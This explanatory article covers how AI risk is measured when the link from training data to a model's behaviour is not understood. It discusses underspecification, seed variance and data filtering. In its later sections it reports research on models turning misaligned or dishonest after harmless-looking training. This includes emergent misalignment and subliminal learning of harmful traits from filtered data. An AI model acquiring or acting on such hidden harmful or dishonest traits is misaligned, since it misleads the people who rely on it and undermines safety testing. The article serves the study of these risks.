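# Measuring AI risk when the link from training data to behaviour is not understood

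## What it takes to measure the risk of an AI system

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an artificial intelligence system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers do it before releasing a system, and companies do it before buying one. Engineers have long estimated the risks of dams and nuclear reactors from their designs, but the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants have no comparable design. A developer trains a model on a very large body of data, then finds out what it does largely by trying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists the resulting difficulties: new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards.

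### What counts as risk

*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. This definition is a common starting point, and the European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same one, combining the probability of harm with its severity.

To use that definition, an assessor has to know what the system will do, how often, and with what effect. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine in one out of every 100,000. That makes ten such answers a day. If one in fifty of the people who get these answers follows the advice and comes to harm, the chatbot injures about 73 people a year. An error in any of the three inputs carries through to the total. If the true rate of dangerous recommendations is one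 in 10,000 conversations, the chatbot injures about 730 people a year.

Only part of that calculation concerns the model. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, argue that probability and severity alone give too little guidance to anyone who wants to reduce a risk, and they borrow a finer division from research on natural disasters. The *hazard* is the source of harm, such as a volcanic eruption. *Exposure* covers the people and buildings within its reach, and *vulnerability* is how badly it would hurt them, which depends on such things as shelters and evacuation plans. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter from the Dutch technical university, turns the division into a product of probabilities:

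P(hazard, exposure and harm) = P(hazard) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × P(harm, given both)

For the chatbot, the wrong dose is the hazard, the people who read it are exposed, and those with no pharmacist to ask are the most vulnerable. Better training would lower the hazard. A notice telling users to check every dose with a pharmacist might cut injuries just as much without changing the model.

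Engineers often report risk as expected loss, which is probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, considered this misleading. In their account, a risk analyst answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. For example, one system might have a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing $1 million in damage, and another a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion. Both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year, yet few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. When the probabilities are uncertain, they wanted a family of such curves.

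Their paper also discusses an objection that critics had raised against a well-known study of reactor safety. Any list of scenarios is finite, so it leaves some out, and those may be the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a last row to the list, "other", with its own probability. They observed that we always have one piece of evidence about this row, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. This is much stronger evidence for a reactor design with decades of operation than for a language model released last month, and a good deal of the argument about AI risk concerns scenarios in the "other" row.

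They also separated two meanings of "probability". A *frequency* is the result of repeated trials and can be counted. A *probability*, as they used the word, expresses a state of knowledge, and it applies to events that will happen once or never. An assessor can estimate the chatbot's rate of wrong doses by counting. The chance that a new model will help somebody cause a catastrophe is a probability in their sense, and counting cannot measure it directly.

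### How a model gets its behaviour

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its *weight*. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Developers train the network in stages.

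*Pretraining* comes first and uses the most data. The model receives a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point predicts the next word or fragment of a word. Each error leads to a small change in the weights. By the end, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds its developer does not want it to produce.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, which the developer has chosen for a purpose. For instance, a developer may turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on several thousand requests paired with good replies. The procedure for changing the weights is much the same as in the original training.

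In *reinforcement learning*, the developer supplies tasks and a way to score the model's attempts at them. The scores may come from a person, a second model trained on people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts are part of the training data, but nobody can inspect them beforehand because the model generates them during training.

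Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more initial training. An assessor who knew the pretraining data perfectly would therefore still be missing much of what shapes a current system.

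### The data-to-behaviour mapping

The relation that leads from all these ingredients to the finished model's conduct is the *data-to-behaviour mapping*. As a function it looks like this:

behaviour = F(D, c, r, x)

Here D is the training data from every stage. The training settings, c, include the size of the network and the size of each adjustment to the weights. The random seed, r, is the number that determines the computer's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The situation, x, is everything the finished model receives in use, from the developer's standing instructions to the user's latest message. The output is a set of probabilities for different responses, because a language model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely candidates. The same question can therefore get a safe answer one time and a dangerous answer another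 time.

Developers know every arithmetic step in F. They wrote the training program and can record each change to each weight, and if they control the hardware and software tightly enough, a second run with the same data, settings and seed will give the same weights. But they don't fully know F, because they have no usable formula for predicting the behaviour from D, c, r and x without training the model and trying it.

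A developer can find out what a set of training data produces by training a model on it, but this is very expensive and gives only part of the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of weights, often billions of them, and the developer can compute what the model does in any situation by running it there. But there are far too many possible situations to run them all, and inspecting the weights does not reveal how the model would behave in the rest. Training therefore shows which weights the data produces, but not how the model behaves across all situations.

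Developers can forecast some averages quite well, such as how accurately a larger model will predict text. But a risk estimate usually depends on particular behaviours in particular situations, which developers can forecast much less well.

### A model whose mapping fits on one line

Compare a model small enough to train on paper. The data are three points, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the model is a straight line through the origin, so training means choosing one number, the slope. The slope with the smallest total squared error is

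slope = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x²) = (2 + 8 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 28/14 = 2

and at x = 10 the model predicts 20.

If someone tampers with the data by changing the last point to (3, 9), the numerator becomes 2 + 8 + 27 = 37. The slope is then 37/14, or about 2.64, and the prediction at x = 10 rises from 20 to about 26.4.

We can calculate this without refitting the line. The formula for the slope multiplies each point's y by its x divided by 14, so the multipliers for the three points are 1/14, 2/14 and 3/14. Raising the last y by 3 therefore adds 9/14 to the slope. The same change to the first point would add only 3/14 and move the prediction to about 22.1. Before fitting the line, an inspector could rank the three points by how much damage a wrong entry would do. The inspector could also work out the exact effect of deleting a point.

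No such ranking is available for a large neural network. Each adjustment during training depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier example. A document's influence therefore varies with when it appears and what else is in the data. A change early in training alters the starting point of every later step. Many different sets of weights may also fit the same data equally well but behave differently on other inputs, a condition known as underspecification.

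The line also shows that complete knowledge of F would not be enough to measure risk. The model will predict 20 at x = 10, but that prediction may be wrong, because all the data lie between 1 and 3 and the world may not follow a straight line out to 10. The formula gives the first input to a risk estimate, which is what the system will do. The estimate also depends on how often people will use the system at inputs like x = 10 and what happens to them when it errs, and these are facts about the world outside the model.

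### Emergent behaviour and unintended consequences

Writers on AI use the word "emergent" for two things. One, under the standard definition that Wei and colleagues gave in 2022, is an ability that larger models have and smaller models do not. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a paper in *Nature*, lists the usual examples, such as arithmetic and translation between pairs of languages that the training data never paired. Bad traits can emerge this way too, and the supplement cites work on racial biases that appear in sufficiently large models. It also notes an objection from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who find this use of the word too broad by the standards of other fields.

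The other meaning of "emergent" is behaviour after training that nobody foresaw, whatever the size of the model. That paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produces broadly harmful behaviour. This effect is emergent in both senses, because the researchers knew of no one who had predicted it and found it to be stronger in larger models.

Each meaning calls for a different check. An assessor can catch an ability that comes with scale by testing the same skill in models of several sizes and watching for a jump, but only if somebody thought to test that skill. Behaviour that nobody foresaw is not on the list of tests, so an assessor has to look for it with a more open-ended search.

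Unintended consequences are a separate problem, because they can follow from familiar behaviour. Researchers at UC Berkeley, commenting on a draft of NIST's guidance, listed emergent properties of AI systems separately from unintended consequences for individuals and society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of such consequences. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken people's critical thinking and encourage them to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness. In such cases the model may do exactly what its developer intended and every test confirmed. The effect on people is unexpected, and no amount of knowledge about F would have revealed it.

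### What makes AI risk hard to measure

NIST's guidance on all this is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary document for organisations that build or use AI. It gives a reason for treating AI apart from ordinary software: the data behind a system can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, and affect how it works in ways that are hard to understand. The framework's chapter on risk lists seven obstacles to measurement:

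- **Third-party components.** A company that builds on someone else's model or data may measure risk differently from the supplier, and the supplier may not disclose its methods.
- **Emergent risks.** Organisations have to identify and track these, and look for ways to measure them.
- **Metrics.** Experts do not agree on robust, verifiable measures, and people can oversimplify or game the ones that exist.
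- **Stage of development.** A measurement early in a system's life may differ from a later one, and a latent risk may grow as the system changes.
- **Real-world settings.** Laboratory results may not match what happens in use.
- **Inscrutability.** The system may be opaque, its documentation may be poor, or the uncertainty may be inherent.
- **Human baseline.** To judge a system that replaces human work, one needs to know how well people do it, and AI systems often do it differently.

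Of the obstacles, inscrutability most closely matches the problem of the missing mapping F, and it makes several of the others worse. Without a usable F, a buyer can't work out how a supplier's model would respond in the buyer's own setting and has to test it again.

Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, consider a company that has to judge a finished model without knowing how it was built. They compare the task to a home inspection. The comparison describes the job fairly, but the tools for assessing AI are less developed. A home inspector knows how roofs and wiring fail, and can trace a damp patch to a short list of causes. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 metrics for fairness alone, with considerable work remaining before an average practitioner could choose among them. They want a good metric to give the same value when the system has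 not changed, measure what it is meant to measure, and differ between two models only when the difference is meaningful for risk. Many assessments produce no numbers. Paté-Cornell observes in a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives, such as a "small" risk.

NIST announces a revision of version 1.0 on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and in July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No revised text had appeared by early December 2026. None of the three deletions affects the definition of risk, but the entry on metrics mentions differences between affected groups and might change. Dickey's *AI by any other name* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence",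 but left existing legal definitions alone for now. A day later, NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title but still listed the framework under the old name.

NIST warns, alongside its list of obstacles, that the inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low. A developer cannot cite the absence of alarming results as proof of safety if the tests could not have produced them, and a critic cannot treat ignorance of how training data leads to behaviour as evidence that a particular model is dangerous. In Kaplan and Garrick's picture, ignorance spreads the family of risk curves further apart, so a wide range of estimates remains open. How wide a range is acceptable depends on risk tolerance, which is the readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve an objective. NIST does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance.

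## What is known about how training data become behaviour

Nobody has a usable formula for how training data become behaviour, but researchers can describe the process in outline and prove exact results about simplified models. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe how patterns in the data shape the structure that forms inside a network during training. That structure then determines how the network generalises, or behaves on inputs unlike those in its training data. They argue that nobody can reliably make AI systems do what people want without a scientific understanding of this whole process.

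### From data to structure to generalisation

"Structure" here means the procedure the weights carry out. One well-studied example in language models is the induction circuit. If a text already contains "the cat" and the word "the" appears again, the circuit makes "cat" more likely as the next word. The circuit forms because real text repeats phrases.

The *loss landscape* connects the training data to the structure inside the trained network. Each point on the landscape is a possible setting of the network's weights, and the height at that point is the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. The data therefore determine the landscape's shape. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill, and the point where it stops determines which procedure the network carries out.

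In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) identified which fragments of text did most to produce the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. They then trained new models, giving those fragments zero, normal, double or quadruple weight. The circuit almost entirely failed to form when the fragments had zero weight, and it formed sooner when they had extra weight. So in a very small model, researchers can change the data and get the structural change they predicted.

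Developers of commercial models shape behaviour much less directly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings both work by changing the data the model is trained on. The developer chooses examples of good behaviour and hopes that training on them produces the right procedure.

Two networks can give equally good answers on the training data but compute them in different ways. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing alone cannot give assurance of safety for a widely used general-purpose system. Their reasoning is sound, because if two procedures agree on every input in a test, no score on that test can distinguish them, however large the test is. But a tester who suspects that a network uses a particular shortcut can write inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so tests are weakest against shortcuts that nobody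 has thought of.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* when it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept back for testing. If performance on held-out data is the only criterion, the choice among those models is arbitrary.

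The straight-line model from the previous section shows how this happens once it has a second input:

prediction = a × x₁ + b × x₂

Suppose the training examples pair the inputs (1, 1) with 2, (2, 2) with 4 and (3, 3) with 6. The two inputs are always equal, so any a and b that add up to 2 fit these data perfectly. But at x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0, the prediction is 10 × a, which could be any number.

The starting weights, which the random seed sets, determine the prediction. Because the inputs are always equal, each training step changes a and b by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. If both start at 0, both end at 1, and the prediction is 10. If a starts at 0.5 and b at −0.5, they end at 1.5 and 0.5, and the prediction is 15. More data with equal inputs would not remove this dependence on the starting weights, but a single example with unequal inputs would. For instance,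 adding (1, 0) with the answer 1 makes a and b both end at 1 from any start.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the solution that best fits the training data is the wrong one. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any copy of the network that predicted those images as well as possible would use them, and would do badly in a clinic where surgeons didn't draw them. When the training process is underspecified, the copies fail differently from one another, so a developer can diagnose the problem by training several copies and testing them all on data unlike the usual data. D'Amour and colleagues did this for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions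 from health records, and found that the copies diverged in all four.

### Copies that differ only by chance

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on the same examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that turned BERT's output into an answer.

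On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then gave them a grammar test designed to catch a model that only checks whether two sentences share the same words. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. On sentences such as "the tourist by the manager saw the artists", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

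A buyer who saw only the standard scores would have considered the 100 copies interchangeable. McCoy and colleagues thought that the loss landscape probably had many equally easy-to-reach low points, and that small chance differences in training determined which one each copy reached. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that used grammar and the copies that matched words lay in separate basins of the landscape.

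Newer models still show this effect. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds on 460 hours of clear recordings. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the share of words that the six versions got wrong differed by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a separate speech collection, it differed by 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the familiar kind of recording did worst. Training on a larger and more varied set of 960 hours reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it. Making three passes through the original 460 hours instead of one increased the effect.

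Safety behaviour also varies between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five such runs for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's scores on a scale of harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A company with a limit of 0.8 might release one version and reject another, although both came from the same data and settings. A safety test result therefore applies only to the weights that were tested, and the assessor has to repeat the test if the supplier repeats the training.

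Other evidence suggests that chance matters less than these cases imply. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and finds that training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models trained from different seeds gave to each next word. The larger models grew more alike late in training, but the smaller ones did not.

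But these studies mostly describe average behaviour, and whether a model gains a particular ability can still depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on the random seed. Larger models were more likely to succeed. Nobody can use McCoy's method to check directly for this effect in a leading system, because training 100 copies at hundreds of millions of dollars each would cost tens of billions.

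### How simplicity competes with accuracy

If many solutions fit the data, which one does training find? The most developed mathematical answer comes from *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has worked on for more than twenty years. It applies to Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the weights. It keeps all of them and gives each a probability, which is higher the better those weights predict the data. The total probability of a region of the landscape is the region's posterior weight. For a region around a low point, the theory gives

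−log(posterior weight) ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

plus a constant that is the same for every region. Here n is the number of training examples, the loss is the average error per example at the low point, and log is the natural logarithm. The quantity λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures how complex the solution is. The region with the lowest total has the most posterior weight.

The coefficient λ measures how fast the set of weight settings near a minimum shrinks as the margin of loss allowed above that minimum gets smaller. Halving a small margin shrinks the set's volume by a factor of 2 to the power λ. For a model with one weight, w, and a loss of w², halving the margin shrinks the range of w by a factor of √2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, so the range shrinks by a factor of only 2 to the power 1/4, and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the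 loss adds nothing to λ. A solution is simple in this sense if its weights can vary a good deal without raising the loss much, and even a network with a billion weights can have a small λ.

Now compare two solutions. A simple one has a loss of 0.101 and a λ of 10. An accurate one has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50. The formula gives these totals:

| Training examples (n) | Simple solution | Accurate solution | More posterior weight |
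|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,102 | 1,461 | Simple |
| 527,000 | 53,359 | 53,359 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 101,138 | 100,691 | Accurate |

The accurate solution fits better from the start, but each example adds only 0.001 to its advantage. The penalty for its complexity is 40 × log n, which the advantage does not match until n reaches about 527,000. The odds then change abruptly. By the formula, another 10,000 examples, or 2% more data, shift them from even to about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the accurate solution.

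A loss gap of 0.001 is easy to overlook. It could mean that the simple solution matches the accurate one on 999 of every 1,000 examples and does worse by one unit of loss on the other. If the difficult cases were ten times rarer, the gap would be 0.0001 and the crossing point would move to about 6.3 million examples. This matters for risk because the cases that cause harm are often rare.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that even if a training set specified the desired conduct perfectly, so that this conduct had the lowest loss, a learner that had seen too few examples could still end up with a simpler and worse substitute. The mathematics allows this, but how often it happens depends on numbers that their paper does not supply. They expect good conduct to be complex and dangerous shortcuts to be simple, but they give no measured complexity (λ) for either in a working assistant. Simplicity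 can also help, as in an experiment they cite by Carroll and colleagues, where the simpler solution generalised and the complex one had memorised its training tasks.

### Does the formula apply to ordinary training?

Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by *stochastic gradient descent* and its variants, which follow a single path downhill using a small batch of examples at each step. The theorem does not guarantee that this path ends where the posterior weight is greatest. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes the theory as exact only for Bayesian learning.

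Some experiments support the hypothesis. Carroll and colleagues found that ordinary training first approached the solution with the lower λ and later moved to the one with the higher λ, much as the posterior weight would shift as n grew. Wang and Murfet used the theory to choose training data. They trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as "(())", but left out every sequence like "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing the networks on the omitted sequences showed which method they had learned, since only a network that counts would accept them.

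Of 100 networks trained on the original data, most learned to count, but some learned to check the nesting. Their average accuracy on the omitted sequences was 31%. Wang and Murfet then added examples that they expected to raise λ for the nesting method. These were almost correctly nested, with an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. All 100 new networks learned to count, and the average accuracy fell to 0.4%. Both methods give the same answers on the added examples, so a person reading the data would have had little reason to expect this change.

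A second set of examples was meant to raise λ for counting. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, as predicted, but the explanation was wrong, because measured λ fell for both methods, and much further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large. The mixture of methods among the original networks also fits poorly with a strict Bayesian reading, unless the two methods have nearly the same λ. When two solutions have equal loss and clearly different λ, the formula puts nearly all the weight on the simpler one.

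Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved without assuming a Bayesian learner that λ limits two other measures of complexity. One is the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards at a low point, which is at most 2λ. This strengthens the case for using λ to describe networks trained in the usual way, but it does not show that ordinary training favours a low λ. Exact values of λ are hard to get. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives formulas for λ in one family of shallow networks, which are far simpler than a language model.

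### Where researchers can already predict the result

In some settings, the mathematics closely matches experiment. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects many of them.

The link from training data to behaviour is clearest in linear models. Researchers can often calculate how a network with several layers will change throughout training if its output is a linear function of its input and the data and starting weights are simple enough. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Many ordinary networks also learn simple functions before complicated ones.

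Under one standard way of setting a network's starting weights, each weight moves less during training as the layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, training becomes a form of linear regression, and researchers can predict the network's average error on new data from the statistics of its inputs. But a network in this limit barely changes its internal representations, and forming useful representations is a large part of what real networks do. A different way of setting the starting weights lets very wide networks form these representations, but the resulting equations are harder to solve. This method still lets developers tune some training settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one.

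For full-sized language models, the main success is in predicting average loss, which falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and weights. Developers can fit the curve to smaller models and extend it to larger ones, but nobody can reliably work out its steepness in advance from the data and the design of the network.

Most of these results concern averages. If a model's loss rises by 10, a very large increase, on one input in 100,000, its average loss rises by only 0.0001. Someone could therefore forecast the average to three decimal places and know nothing about rare, dangerous answers. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this focus. They compare the theory they expect to physics and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, with much that resembles biology in between.

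### Is a theory necessary, and is it possible?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer an objection to their programme, that developers can do without a theory because they built today's systems largely by trial and error and may be able to make them safe in the same way. They cite the history of steam power. Engineers built the early engines by tinkering, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government inquiries. Safe operation came to require thermodynamics, and nuclear reactors depend on theory even more.

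The comparison is weaker than it looks, because safety valves came into use more than a century before thermodynamics, and inspectors can pressure-test a boiler without knowing the physics of heat. The history shows that theory helps when people use a technology in new conditions, but some safeguards can come before it. The seed experiments are a better argument for theory. Trial and error worked for McCoy and colleagues because they could train 100 copies and already suspected which shortcut to look for. The developer of a leading model has one copy, or a few, and does not know all the shortcuts. A theory would replace experiments that are too expensive for that developer to run.

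Other critics accept that understanding would be useful but think it is out of reach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond that researchers have already found meaningful structure inside large language models using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into simpler parts. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the interior of a star seems less accessible than anywhere else in the universe, but went on to study it.

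The discoveries inside language models show that some of what is in there is intelligible, but not that anyone can predict the structure from the training data, or behaviour in a new situation from the structure. Eddington's example is also a favourable one, because much about a star follows from bulk quantities such as temperature and pressure. Theorists of neural networks already predict bulk quantities better than particular behaviours. The paper concedes that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be unattainable.

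Simon and colleagues are more optimistic, though they expect a theory that covers large language models to take considerable time. In the nearer term, they hope for partial theories that help with particular tasks, such as choosing training settings or tracing a behaviour to the examples behind it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) examines how many partial statements of a goal a learner must see before it also does well on those it has not seen. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the seen and unseen statements are related. Those assumptions are hard to justify for a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer cannot list everything that users will ask it to do.

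## Checking the training data before training

An assessor can start by examining the training data, even without a theory that predicts behaviour from it. This takes far fewer resources than training and can prevent a problem before the model exists. The assessor can read a sample, run a filter that removes unwanted documents, or give the whole dataset a risk score. Reading and filtering both assume that harmful behaviour comes from data that look harmful. This is often true, but since 2025 researchers have found many cases of harmful behaviour that came from data that looked harmless.

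### What filters catch

A filter may be a list of forbidden words or a *classifier*, which is a model that labels each document as acceptable or not. Suppose a pretraining set has ten million documents, and 10,000 of them explain how to grow dangerous pathogens. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly rejects 1% of everything else will remove 9,500 harmful documents and 99,900 harmless ones. The developer can estimate both error rates by having people label a sample. But 500 harmful documents remain, and the developer can't tell from the error rates whether those are enough for the model being trained to learn the subject.

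The Center for AI Safety's *Prophet Arena* reports that simple filters applied to pretraining data reduce hazardous capabilities. This makes sense, because a model will struggle to supply facts it has never read and can't work out.

Visible content also affects what a model tends to do (its propensities). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Somebody reading the documents could have guessed the direction of the change, though not its size.

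In other cases, reading the data would have given little warning. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained partly on a dataset of business skills. The data looked like ordinary post-training material, but after deployment it turned out to have made the model more dishonest.

### Subliminal learning

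The strongest challenge to filtering is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a *teacher* and a *student* made from the same language model. In the main experiment, the researchers instructed the teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every answer that broke a strict number format. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers and asked it about its favourite animal without the instruction about owls.

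*Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, whose teacher had no favourite. The control is needed because fine-tuning on lists of numbers might change a model's answers about animals regardless of the teacher's preference.

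Teachers passed on harmful traits in the same way. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, a teacher that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that was harmless and reached the right answer, but the student trained on it still became misaligned.

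Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed signs of the traits. They asked language models to detect the traits, showed a model the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits. Changing the student model gave stronger evidence that the filters were not at fault. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the numbers had contained a coded message about owls, a different model should have been able to learn it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting weights.

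The effect also occurs with ordinary text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for dolphins to paraphrase text, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. The student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. Someone reading the contradictory text before training would, if anything, have expected the preference to fall.

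### Why the content need not matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of training on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a compact form of the result. Let t be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let s be the student's first step. For a student that minimises squared error,

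s ≈ η × G × t, where G is the average of JᵀJ over the training inputs

Here η is the size of the training step. J records how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly, and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying both sides by t shows whether the student moves the same way as the teacher:

t · s ≈ η × (average of |J × t|²)

The quantity J × t is how far the teacher's outputs on these inputs moved when it acquired the trait. The formula squares this quantity, so the right-hand side can't be negative. It is zero only if, to this approximation, acquiring the trait left those outputs unchanged.

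A model with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. Its "number" output is a + b, its "owl" output is a, and both weights start at 0. The developer creates the teacher by raising a to 0.3, which also raises the teacher's number output to 0.3. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on the teacher's number output. Both weights affect that output equally, so each training step raises them by the same amount, and the student matches the teacher's number output when a and b are both 0.15. Its owl output is then 0.15, half the teacher's, although the training data never included an owl output. A student that started with both weights at 0.5 would have a number output of 1, so training on the same data would lower both weights and therefore its owl output.

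The theorem covers only the first small step, and real training takes thousands. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee weakens once teacher and student have both taken several steps, although part of the alignment between them survives. Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured this in a small network in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that its training ignored. They trained the student only to copy those three outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

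The student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of training steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that slight component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the three outputs as well as before. So a tiny bias that recurs over many steps can add up to a large change in behaviour. But Kitkana and Arora had to know which ability to look for before they could remove the bias.

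### When traits do not pass on

In experiments with language models, data from a flawed model contaminates its copies in fewer cases than the theorem might suggest. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose *rank* sets how much it can change. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

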